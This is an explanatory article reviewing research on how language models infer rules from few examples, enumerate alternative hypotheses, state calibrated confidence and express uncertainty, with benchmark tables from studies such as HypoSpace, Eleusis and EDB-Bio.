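In a block puzzle with two occupied squares, where each stack can be one, two or three blocks high, nine arrangements fit. A model asked nine times might give the heights (1,1) four times, (1,2) twice, (2,1) twice and (2,2) once. Every answer fits, so validity is 100%. The nine answers include only four different arrangements, out of nine possible, so uniqueness and recovery are both 44%. The model never proposed a stack three blocks high, yet it would have scored full marks every time on a test that required only one arrangement. Another model could reach the same recovery with nine different answers, five of them invalid because they contain floating blocks. Its validity would be 44% and its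 uniqueness 100%.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives validity, then recovery, for the hardest version of each puzzle in the main experiment.

| | Causal (six parts) | Blocks (27 arrangements fit) | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100%, 99% | 100%, 99% | 65%, 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100%, 99% | 100%, 95% | 52%, 47% |
| Grok-4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 41%, 37% |
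| DeepSeek-R1 | 98%, 80% | 99%, 85% | 41%, 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 59%, 51% | 62%, 49% | 37%, 24% |
| GPT-4o | 73%, 7% | 19%, 14% | 68%, 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10%, 2% | 11%, 6% | 67%, 11% |

On the formula puzzles, GPT-4o had the highest validity but one of the lowest recovery rates, as it mostly repeated a few formulas that worked. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 found nearly every solution to the other two puzzles, so the researchers gave them larger versions. Their recovery fell to between 58% and 72% with 160 causal networks to find, and to between 65% and 79% with 125 block arrangements, but their validity stayed at 100%.

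The researchers attribute the loss of variety to "mode collapse", in which a model puts most of its probability on a few answers. If a model gives hypothesis h with probability p(h) at each of N independent requests, it misses h every time with probability (1 − p(h))^N. The expected share of fitting hypotheses that it finds is the average of 1 − (1 − p(h))^N over all of them. Suppose four of the 27 block arrangements share 95% of the probability. In 27 requests, the model will find on average at most 4 + 27 × 0.05 = 5.35 arrangements, or about 20% of them. Tripling the requests raises this limit only to about 30%.

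This explanation fits GPT-4o better than the strongest models. A model that spread its probability evenly over 27 arrangements and answered each request independently would expect to recover only 64% of them, because it would repeat some by chance. Independent requests therefore cannot explain scores of 99%. The paper calls the requests independent, but it also lists the model's earlier answers among the inputs to each new one, and the high scores make sense only if the models could see those answers and avoid them. On the larger puzzles, an even spread with no memory would give about 63%, close to what the three strong models achieved. Their results are thus weak evidence that they favour a few answers, but do suggest that they lose track of their earlier answers when the list grows long.

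### What counts as a different rule

The formula puzzles had the lowest recovery, partly because of how hypotheses are counted. The checking program treats "mother and father" and "father and mother" as the same formula, but it counts less obvious rewritings as separate hypotheses. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are only 16 possible patterns of results, and one observation leaves eight. One puzzle with a single observation has 40 hypotheses, so many of them must make the same prediction in every case, just as (−1)^n and cos(nπ) do for whole numbers. The differences may matter to a biologist if each formula stands for a different mechanism, but a model that omits some of them hasn't necessarily overlooked a different prediction. The block puzzles avoid this problem because every arrangement is physically different.

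Chen and colleagues also asked three models to explain their reasoning on the puzzle with 40 formulas, then searched the text for key phrases. GPT-4o found nine formulas and wrote that it had covered the possibilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both wrote that they were stopping because they had given enough or because the list had no end. The list does end, but a reader who saw that second reason would still know that other formulas exist, while a reader who relied on GPT-4o's claim would think there were none. These results come from one puzzle and a keyword search, so they illustrate the behaviour but don't measure how often it occurs.

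All three models started with short formulas and neglected the longer ones. In the hardest formula puzzles, none of the seven models found any of the fitting formulas with four or five operators. Neither making the sampling more random nor tripling the number of requests consistently helped. Asking for formulas of a specified length raised recovery from 5% to 14% for GPT-4o but lowered it from 26% to 6% for DeepSeek-R1. This method also required knowing how many fitting formulas there were of each length, which an ordinary user would not know.

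Finally, the researchers tested the models on real genetic data from yeast. The data consist of 13 results showing whether the yeast survives without each of six related genes, and without certain pairs of them. GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered every hypothesis, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 86%, and the other three models proposed none that fitted. These scores do not support the paper's introduction, which states that over 100 valid hypotheses fit the observations and that models show the same collapse as in the puzzles. All the scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that the models were tested on a set of about seven hypotheses. The figure of 100 may be the count before all the results for pairs were included, since each of those results can rule out more hypotheses.

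### Good predictions from a poor rule

HypoSpace checks every proposed rule against the observations. This matters because a model can predict well while stating a rule that contradicts some of what it has seen. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, found this with GPT-4 in a task that psychologists had already given to people. In the task, a hidden rule such as "blue or small" determines which objects an invented word such as "wudsy" applies to. GPT-4 worked through about 75 objects in 25 groups. Before each group, it saw the correct labels for all the earlier ones, then had to state the rule concisely and label the new objects.

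For the 34 rules that combine features with words like "and", "or" and "not", GPT-4 labelled 93.4% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of the task, about the same as people. The rules it stated fit 90.1% of the earlier labels on average. By the end, it had stated a rule equivalent to the true one in 44.1% of cases, compared with 82.4% for a Bayesian learner.

In the other cases, GPT-4's final rule got some of the earlier labels wrong, which is a more basic fault than failing to mention alternatives. Loo and colleagues count a final rule as a match if it reproduces every earlier label, so a rival rule that fitted equally well would have counted as a match. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, GPT-4's final rule was "small triangle or rectangle", which accounts for only 70% of the labels.

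The Bayesian learner had advantages over GPT-4 because its designers tuned it to human answers and gave it a set of logical operators, including "if and only if". That operator makes it easy to express rules of the form "one or the other but not both", which GPT-4 had particular trouble with. The comparison also did not test whether either learner recognised that other rules fit the examples, because the researchers took only the Bayesian learner's most probable rule and asked GPT-4 for a single rule. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models, but anyone can repeat the check by applying a model's stated rule to the examples in the prompt.

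### Is the simplest rule enough?

A model could be justified in naming only one rule if that rule is the simplest. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, tested whether models choose the simplest explanation. Their benchmark, INABHYD, describes invented categories and asks the model to supply missing facts that explain a set of observations. In one example, sarpers and rompuses are kinds of dalpist. Pamela is a sarper, Amy is a rompus, Jerry is a dalpist, and all three are "rainy". The expected hypothesis is "dalpists are rainy", but "sarpers are rainy", "rompuses are rainy" and "Jerry is rainy" would together explain the same observations.

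Both answers count towards weak accuracy, which requires only that the hypotheses explain all the observations, but only the expected answer counts towards strong accuracy. Sun and Saparov also calculate a quality score, which is zero if the hypotheses do not explain the observations. Otherwise, it is the average number of times each hypothesis is used as a step in explaining an observation, divided by the same average for the expected answer. "Dalpists are rainy" is used three times, while the three narrower statements are used once each, so the narrower set scores 1/3.

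When a puzzle had one missing fact and a single level of categories, every model in the main comparison scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Scores fell as puzzles had more levels and more missing facts. In the deepest puzzles with several missing facts, every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but rarely found the simplest explanation. GPT-5.4 and o3, two models trained to reason at length, did better than Llama 3 70B, but their strong accuracy was still lower than their weak accuracy. Some models reversed a statement, writing "all mammals are cats" for "all cats are mammals". Others repeated an observation as its own explanation.

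These failures don't necessarily contradict the preference for short formulas in HypoSpace, because the two papers measure simplicity differently. HypoSpace counts the operators within a formula, while the other paper considers how much each statement explains. A list of short statements can therefore be simple by the first measure but wasteful by the second.

A model could score perfectly on strong accuracy without recognising alternatives, because the metric measures only which hypothesis the model chooses. Sun and Saparov regard simpler hypotheses as more probable, which is a reason to put the simplest one first. How much more probable it is depends on the prior, and in their puzzles the general statement is correct because the puzzle generator put it there. Outside such puzzles, simplicity can also conflict with the size principle, which would favour a narrower hypothesis if someone had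 picked Pamela, Amy and Jerry at random from all rainy things.

Whether the model should mention the other explanations depends mainly on what the user will do next. All the explanations make the same predictions about Pamela, Amy and Jerry, but they differ on a dalpist of a new kind, which is rainy if "dalpists are rainy" and may not be under the narrower statements. A user who wants to know about that dalpist needs to be told that the observations don't settle whether it is rainy. For a user who only wants to know about another sarper, the extra explanation would add little. A short warning is often enough. For example, a model can say that the heights of some blocks are unknown without listing all 27 arrangements.

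### Questions that the information does not settle

None of these three studies tests whether a model will say, without being asked for alternatives, that the information is insufficient. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, 2026) comes closer, but it studies recognition of indeterminacy in general. It is not strictly about few-example induction, because the models reason from stated preferences instead of inferring a rule from observations. The central mistake is similar, though. A model fills a gap in the information with an assumption and then answers as if the information were sufficient.

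Suppose a person ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, burgers, jambalaya. She should prefer pizza and burgers to sushi and jambalaya, since each dish in the first pair beats one in the second. The ranking does not settle whether she prefers pizza and jambalaya to sushi and burgers, because values that fit it can give either answer. If the dishes are worth 10, 3, 2 and 1 to her, pizza and jambalaya win 11 to 5. If they are worth 5, 4, 3 and 1, sushi and burgers win 7 to 6.

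Hosseini and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B both settled and unsettled questions, usually 30 of each. A model got an unsettled question right only if it said that the answer could not be determined. On complete rankings of 50 items, all four models answered every settled comparison correctly. On the unsettled ones, GPT-5.2 abstained 17% of the time, and the other three models never did. They nearly always chose the bundle that contained the highest-ranked item, even when the other bundle had more than 20 items.

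This is arguably a reasonable guess, and a model that says it is guessing may deserve credit, so the researchers rescored the answers, accepting any that openly stated the assumption. The best score rose only to 23%. Depending on the model, between 70% and 100% of answers applied the rule without mentioning it. When the researchers let the models write and run code, the programs had the same assumption built in, and every answer to these unsettled comparisons was wrong.

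A high rate of abstention can also be misleading. In another task, the prompt listed pairwise preferences, and the model had to work out whether a chain of them connected two items. With 150 preferences in the list, GPT-5.2 identified 97% of the pairs that had no connecting chain, and GPT-OSS-120B identified all of them. But when a chain of nine did exist, they found it only 17% and 23% of the time, respectively, often answering "cannot be determined" because they had stopped searching too soon. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every chain but never reported that one was missing. When the researchers offered "not enough information" as a multiple-choice option, Claude identified every pair without a chain, but its accuracy on the pairs with a chain fell from 100% to 33%.

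### Warnings and demonstrations

The researchers then tried several prompts on the bundle comparisons. These included a general caution that the preferences might not determine an answer, a specific caution naming the kind of comparison that could go wrong, and demonstrations, which were worked examples that ended in "cannot be determined". Each cell gives accuracy on settled questions, then on unsettled ones.

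| Prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| "Not enough information" as an option | 97%, 0% | 83%, 37% |
| General caution | 43%, 80% | 73%, 63% |
| Specific caution | 73%, 27% | 27%, 93% |
| Demonstrations | 93%, 10% | 97%, 83% |

The cautions mostly led models to abstain too often instead of committing too often. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the general caution much as GPT-5.2 did. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 47% on settled questions and rose from 0% to 93% on unsettled ones. Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how common unsettled questions are, which users seldom know in advance. If half of the questions are unsettled, the general caution raises GPT-5.2's overall accuracy from 50% to about 62%. If a tenth are, it lowers accuracy from 90% to about 47%.

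Hosseini and colleagues conclude that no prompt calibrates the models. Bundle demonstrations came close to doing so for GPT-OSS-120B, which lost only one of 30 settled questions and identified most of the unsettled ones. But the benefit did not carry over to other kinds of missing information. When asked about an item that the person had never ranked, no model marked any of the questions as unanswerable without demonstrations. Demonstrations with questions of this kind raised the rate to 97% for Claude, 90% for Gemini and 83% for GPT-OSS-120B, but all three stayed at zero with the bundle demonstrations. GPT-5.2 hardly improved with either set, reaching 10% and 13%.

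The researchers infer that the models copied the pattern in the demonstrations without learning to check whether they had enough information. The results for those three models support this. A bundle demonstration shows that two complete sets of items can be impossible to compare, but it doesn't draw attention to missing items. Choosing the right demonstration would require already knowing what was missing from the question.

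GPT-5.2 may still be able to recognise a missing item, despite its low scores here. When the researchers added "if known" to similar questions elsewhere in the study, it gave the correct response every time. Permission to abstain also helped on harder problems, which asked for a way to match people or allocate houses under conditions that no arrangement could meet. GPT-5.2 correctly reported that there was no solution in 0 of 180 attempts when the prompt did not mention that possibility, and in 109 of 180 when the prompt allowed an empty answer. But the same permission lowered its success rate from 40% to 23% on one type of solvable problem with 30 participants on each side.

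## Does stated confidence in an inferred rule match how often the rule is right?

A model that names only one rule can still express uncertainty by giving the probability that the rule is right, but that figure is useful only if the model is well calibrated. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, tested calibration with Eleusis, a card game Robert Abbott designed in the 1950s as a simulation of scientific discovery.

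### A card game with a hidden rule

In the original game, one player invents a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to work it out by playing cards. In Louapre's version, a language model plays alone. It holds 12 cards, plays one each turn, and learns at once whether the card fits the rule. On any turn it can also announce a guess at the rule. A round lasts at most 30 turns.

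There are 26 secret rules. Some concern single cards, such as "only red cards". Others depend on the previous card, such as "after a red card the rank must not fall, and after a black card it must not rise". Each model played 78 rounds, three for each rule, with different random seeds to vary the shuffle.

Every turn, the model had to write down its best current rule and its confidence in it from 0 to 10, where 7 meant a 70% chance of being correct. Whenever its confidence was 5 or higher, Louapre checked the rule without telling the model the result. The checks therefore cover rules that the model held but did not announce.

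Louapre judges a proposed rule by which cards it allows, not by its wording. Another language model translates the rule into code. A program then simulates 100 random continuations of the game, each up to 40 turns long, and tests all 52 cards at every turn. The proposed rule counts as correct only if it gives the same result as the secret rule every time. Because the simulation starts from the current position, a rule can pass even if it differs from the secret one in cases that can no longer occur. For example, if the secret rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red, only red cards can follow, so "only red cards" also passes.

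The opening turns of a round clearly involve generalising from few examples, but later turns may follow more than 20 cards, and the published calibration results combine all turns. The model also chooses which cards to play, so the size principle does not apply, as with weak sampling. How confident the model should be in a rule that fits the cards therefore depends on its prior. The only hint in the prompt about what that prior should be was that the rules are usually simple enough to state in a sentence.

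### When a guess is worth making

The scoring rewards a model for knowing when it has enough evidence:

score = 31 − turns taken − 2 × wrong guesses

Suppose the model thinks its rule has a probability p of being right. If it guesses now and is right, it saves the one point that another turn would cost. If it is wrong, it loses two points. Guessing now is better on average when

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, which means p > 2/3.

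A calibrated model should therefore guess at a confidence of 7 or more. This calculation assumes that a model with the right rule would otherwise guess it on the next turn. If it would wait k turns instead, guessing now saves k points, and the threshold falls to 2/(k + 2). For a model that would wait four more turns, guessing is worthwhile at any confidence above one third. A wrong guess also has some value, because it eliminates a false rule.

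### What the models did

Louapre found that when models reported 80% confidence, their rules were often right only about 20% of the time. If the 80% were accurate, guessing immediately would gain 0.4 points on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). At the actual success rate, it would lose an average of 1.4 points.

Most models guessed less often than their stated confidence justified, which protected them from some of these losses. They often guessed when they reported a confidence of 8, but rarely when they reported less. Gemini 3 Flash, on its low reasoning setting, guessed only a third of the time when it reported 9. A player who believed its rule had a 90% chance of being right, and wanted the highest score, would guess every time. The model's stated confidence was therefore a poor guide to when it would guess, as well as to its accuracy.

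The original report, published in February 2026, covered 12 models. Hugging Face, the AI company where Louapre works, has since published a web version that adds GPT 5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, bringing the total to 15, although its abstract still gives the total as 12. Neither version includes more recent models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two GPT 5.2 models were the best calibrated. GPT 5.2 Pro was slightly underconfident when it reported a confidence of 8 or 9, although the report states that all models were overconfident. It solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but came fifth on score because it typically had the right rule for 4.6 turns before announcing it. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, averaging 17.3 points per round, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 with 17.0.

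Louapre summarises this trade-off with a "boldness index", which subtracts the points lost by waiting from the points lost through wrong guesses:

boldness = 2 × wrong guesses per round − turns spent waiting with the right rule

| | Wrong guesses per round | Turns waiting | Boldness index | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.13 | 4.6 | −4.3 | 4.9 |
| GPT 5.2 (high reasoning) | 0.28 | 3.5 | −2.9 | 4.1 |
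| Gemini 3 Flash (low reasoning) | about 1 | about 2 | about 0 | about 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 4.6 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two. An index near zero means the two kinds of loss are about equal, but both can still be large. DeepSeek V3.2's losses are almost perfectly balanced, yet it lost nearly as many points as GPT 5.2 Pro. A developer can use the index to tell whether a model should guess earlier or later, but not to measure how well the model judges its own rules.

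### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

Averaged over the 26 rules, the original 12 models found the secret rule in about 72% of rounds. The 20% success rate is lower because the calibration results count turns, not rounds. A round ends when a model finds the rule and announces it, so a success adds few turns to the count, while a model that never finds the rule can report high confidence in one wrong rule after another until turn 30.

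Each of the 12 models reported a confidence of 5 or more on 664 to 1,219 turns, or roughly 9 to 16 turns per round. Most models announced the right rule within about a turn of finding it, so they could be right on only about two of those turns per round. Even a model that solved every round this way would be right in at most about 24% of these reports.

The gap between confidence and accuracy looks much worse when counted by turn than it would by round, but the models are still miscalibrated. By turn 20, a model has evidence that the simple rules have failed and that it has not yet found the answer, so a calibrated player would report confidence below 5 on most turns of a long round. The prompt did make calibration harder by including the models' own reasoning from only the last three turns. It showed every card and every wrong guess they had announced, but not how many of their earlier confident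 rules had failed without being announced.

This way of counting also favours models that wait before announcing a rule. Suppose two models find the rule on the same turn and both report 80% confidence from then on. One announces it immediately and is right on one turn, while the other waits four more turns and is right on five. The second will appear better calibrated, even though both found the rule at the same time. This may partly explain the GPT 5.2 models' good calibration.

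Announced guesses are a check on calibration that depends less on the length of a round. On its low setting, Gemini 3 Flash almost never guessed unless its confidence was 9 or 10. It made about one wrong guess per round, and a round can contain at most one right guess, so no more than about half of its guesses were right, well below the 90% or more that it reported. About 88% of GPT 5.2 Pro's announced guesses were right, judging by its figures for solved rounds and wrong guesses.

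Another possible explanation is that the test of equivalence is too strict, since a rule that is wrong about a single card counts as wrong. In one round, the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, and the accepted cards so far were 6♠ 6♦ 9♠ 9♦ 7♠ 7♦ 9♠. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed a rule that included the pairs but added that spades and diamonds must alternate and that no rank may appear more than twice. The suits had alternated only by coincidence, and the three accepted nines already broke the limit on ranks. The simulation gave Haiku no credit for the pairs, though a more lenient grader might have given some.

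However, strict marking cannot explain most of the gap, because GPT 5.2 Pro's rules were tested in the same way, and its high-confidence rules passed at least as often as its stated confidence implied. For the same reason, the model that translates rules into code cannot have made many mistakes, at least with rules stated as clearly as GPT 5.2 Pro's.

### Hard rules and easy rules

The difficulty of the rules probably contributes as well. The 12 models found 14 of the 26 rules in at least 89% of rounds, but found six in fewer than half. The hardest was paired ranks, which they found in 8% of rounds. Rounds with hard rules last longer, so they account for a disproportionate share of the turns in the calibration results.

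Overconfidence tends to be worst on hard problems. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on several sets of questions. In one set, the model received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at death, and gave the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models reported 34% on average, but the true figure was 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, they reported 81%, but the true figure was 92%. As the task became easier, confidence rose less than the true probability did.

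Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard–easy effect. Michael and colleagues suggest that it arises because confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. If a model's confidence varies partly at random, some of the answers it rates at 80% will have a much lower chance of being right, because random error pushed the rating up. Louapre checked only rules that a model had rated 5 or higher, so the checks included errors of this kind but missed correct rules rated 3 or 4.

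The five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested adjusted to difficulty much better than the other six. Nearly all the models tested in Eleusis can also reason at length, but most were badly overconfident. One likely reason for the difference is that anyone can tell a life-span question is hard when the margin is only one year. In Eleusis, a player who has had three red cards accepted cannot tell whether the rule is "only red cards" or something far more complicated.

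### Probabilities for scientific hypotheses

Calibrated confidence also matters when a model is given a hypothesis and only has to weigh the evidence. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test of this, EDB-Bio, from published biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a particular drug raises a particular gene's activity in one line of cancer cells. The model receives the results of up to 16 other experiments, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers know the answer from an experiment they withhold from the model.

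This is a few-example task in that the model must judge a new case from a handful of results. But the results are not all examples of one rule, and the model can also use information about biology from its training.

About half of the hypotheses in the test are true, and always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The table compares the models' Brier scores with this baseline. "Ranking" is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a true hypothesis than to a false one, and "calibration gap" is the average difference between the stated probability and the actual frequency of true hypotheses.

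| | Brier score | Ranking | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B, without reasoning | 0.334 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 0.297 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.82 | 0.07 |

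The four untrained entries at the top could tell true hypotheses from false ones better than chance, but always saying 50% would have scored better than the probabilities they gave. The paper says that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were "not significantly better" than that baseline, which scores 0.25 (lower is better). This understates how poorly they did, since the 95% intervals for both lie entirely above 0.25. Results varied by field, and Claude Opus 5 beat the baseline with a score of 0.20 on links between genetic variants and human traits.

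Igoe and colleagues call the untrained models underconfident because the models gave the hypotheses too low a probability of being true. The same behaviour can count as overconfidence in Eleusis. Suppose a model gives a 10% probability to each of a group of hypotheses, of which 40% are true. It then gives a 90% probability that each one is false, but only 60% are false. Its Brier score would be 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, about the same as that of Qwen3 without reasoning. A model whose only fault was staying too close to 50% could not score worse than 0.25.

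The models' low probabilities may have been sensible before the researchers balanced the test so that half of the hypotheses were true. In one of the three fields, each hypothesis is that a line of cancer cells needs a certain gene to grow. The researchers chose genes that between 2% and 50% of cell lines need, so most random pairings of these genes and cell lines would give a false hypothesis. The models couldn't know from the standard prompt that the test was balanced. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their ranking worse.

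### Training a model to state probabilities

The Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on 96,000 further cases of the same kind. Two of them state a probability in words, and their reward for each answer was 1 minus its Brier score. If a model states p for a hypothesis whose probability of being true is q, the expected Brier score is

q × (1 − p)^2 + (1 − q) × p^2,

which is smallest when p = q. A model therefore does best by stating the probability it actually has reason to hold. The third version, the classifier, produces a number directly instead of writing one out.

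All three trained models had Brier scores well below 0.25, and the two that state probabilities almost eliminated their calibration gap. Some of this improvement probably comes from learning the 50% base rate, which was the same in the training and test cases. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, its calibration carried over but its ability to rank hypotheses did not. They acknowledge that calibration may have carried over because every field had the same base rate. Many test answers in the genetics field had also appeared as evidence in the training cases, but removing the overlapping cases changed the trained models' average Brier scores by no more than 0.005.

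Igoe and colleagues also revealed the evidence one result at a time and recorded the model's probability after each. They compared the size of each change with what the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the changes were the right size on average, and a lower slope means they were too large. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13. When it moved from 50% to 80%, for example, the evidence justified a move to only about 54% on average. After training, the same model had a slope of 0.89. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had slopes between these two.

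Part of this apparent overreaction is random variation, because most of the models sampled each probability and might have given a different one for the same evidence. The classifier involves no sampling and had the best Brier score, yet its slope was only 0.41. A model can therefore give good probabilities overall without responding to each new result by the right amount.

A calibrated model may still use its probabilities poorly. When Igoe and colleagues asked models directly which experiment to look at next, the trained model chose no better than the others. Training helped only when a separate procedure used the trained classifier's probabilities to calculate which experiment would reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, compared with at most 0.062 when a model chose directly. In Eleusis, GPT 5.2 Pro similarly judged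 its rules accurately but waited too long to announce them.

### How the reporting scale affects confidence

Stated confidence also depends on the scale a model is given. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions, and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 reported 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions.

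Reasoning models may round their confidence figures less than ordinary chat models do. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91% of the chat models' figures were multiples of five, compared with 61% for reasoning models and 18% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Dai and Wang then changed the scale and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, meta-d′, starts with the shares of right and wrong answers that received high confidence. It converts both shares to positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts the second from the first. If 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers received high confidence, the result would be 0.84 − (−0.52), or about 1.37. A value of zero means that confidence carries no information about correctness.

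| | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |

The 0–20 scale gave the best result for these four models and for the other three that Dai and Wang compared. The differences are modest, and some may depend on the cut-off for high confidence, which was 90% of the scale in one version of the measure and 95% in another. Only a 10 is above the 90% cut-off on the 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 are above it on the 0–20 scale. This could put the 0–10 scale at a disadvantage, but it does not explain why 0–20 also did better than 0–100.

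The models adapted poorly to unusual confidence scales. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, their ratings clustered near the top, and every model's ratings were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71% and 83% of their ratings were still multiples of five. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

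Eleusis used the 0–10 scale, which did slightly worse than 0–100 for six of the seven models in Dai and Wang's comparison. Rounding to the nearest whole number shifts a probability by at most five percentage points, so it cannot turn 20% into 80%. A finer scale might still help a model distinguish its better rules from its weaker ones, although their comparison did not test inferred rules.

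## How is the explicitness of an answer rated?

People seldom ask a chat assistant for a confidence figure, so they usually have to judge its uncertainty from the wording of its answer. Wording can also explain why a conclusion is uncertain, which a number cannot. Explicitness is harder to measure than calibration, though, because someone has to read each answer and decide what uncertainty it expresses.

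### Four things to look for

Suppose a user's last three orders from an online shop each took two days to arrive. She placed all three on a Monday, and she asks when an order placed on a Friday will come. Here are three invented answers:

- A bare rule: "Delivery takes two days, so it will arrive on Sunday."
- A vague hedge: "It will probably arrive on Sunday, but delivery times may vary."
- A specific qualification: "Probably Sunday, if the courier delivers at weekends. You placed all three earlier orders on a Monday, so they don't show whether a weekend causes a delay. If you have ever ordered on a Friday, check how long that parcel took."

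A rater can check each answer for four separate things. The rubric below is an illustration, not an established scale.

| | Admits uncertainty | Names a limit of the evidence | States an assumption | Says what would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare rule | No | No | No | No |
| Vague hedge | Yes | No | No | No |
| Specific qualification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third answer states a limit of the evidence because it identifies what is missing from these three orders, and the user can see that the gap affects her question. "Delivery times may vary" does not count as a limit of the evidence, because it would be just as true after three hundred orders spread across every day of the week.

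An answer can contain any of the four without the others. "If the courier delivers at weekends, it will arrive on Sunday" states an assumption but expresses no doubt about it. The rubric also does not measure whether the answer is right or whether it needed qualifying. If the user had mentioned that the shop guarantees Sunday delivery, most of the third answer would be unnecessary. A high score is not always better, because a model that hedged every answer would always pass the first column.

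### Matching phrases and counting hedges

The easiest way to rate answers is string matching, in which a program searches for fixed phrases such as "cannot be determined" or "I don't know". This works well if the prompt specifies which phrase to use. In free text, it misses any wording that the researcher did not anticipate. A search for those two phrases would match none of the three delivery answers.

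Hedge detection uses a longer list of words, such as "may", "probably" and "suggests", or a classifier trained to recognise them. It would separate the bare rule from the other two answers, but it could wrongly rank the vague answer above the specific one, because the vague answer contains two common hedges, "probably" and "may", and the specific one contains only "probably".

Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, compared hedge counts with human ratings of certainty. Trained raters scored how certain scientific findings from news reports and research abstracts sounded, on a six-point scale. The number of hedges in a sentence had a correlation of 0.55 with its rating, so it explained only about 30% of the variation. For example, one sentence expressed strong doubt by calling for further research into whether a relationship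 was causal, but it contained no word on the hedge list.

Even 30% may be too high. Pei and Jurgens chose the first 1,000 sentences so that half had no hedges and half had at least one, whereas most scientific findings sound certain. When they trained a simple statistical model on how often each hedge word appeared, its predictions did not correlate with the ratings of new sentences. A language model trained on the full sentences reached a correlation of 0.63.

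The six-point scale can handle unexpected wording because people read the whole sentence. But it records only how certain a sentence sounds, not why, so the vague and specific delivery answers could get the same rating. Pei and Jurgens therefore had raters mark six aspects of each finding separately, including its probability, numbers and conditions. They marked fewer than 10% of the conditions as uncertain. A phrase such as "if the courier delivers at weekends" might therefore barely change a certainty rating, even though it states the assumption the user most needs to check.

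### Using a language model as the rater

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used one in *AbstentionBench* to test 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lack a definite answer. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight. In other cases, the researchers removed essential facts from mathematics and science problems. These questions lack a fact rather than further examples, so they are only indirectly relevant to generalising from few examples. In both cases, however, the rater must decide whether an answer acknowledges what is missing.

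The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each question and answer and decides whether the answer is an abstention. Its instructions for underspecified questions are roughly as follows:

- An answer counts as an abstention if it recognises that the question is unclear or incomplete, and either asks for clarification or offers a balanced statement that covers several possibilities.
- An answer does not count if it gives a single response without a disclaimer, without challenging the question and without doubting its own accuracy.

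The answer that only states a rule about deliveries clearly fails. The other two fall between the descriptions, because each gives a single prediction with a disclaimer. The judge could reasonably accept both, but a "yes" or "no" would not show that only one of them explains what the evidence lacks.

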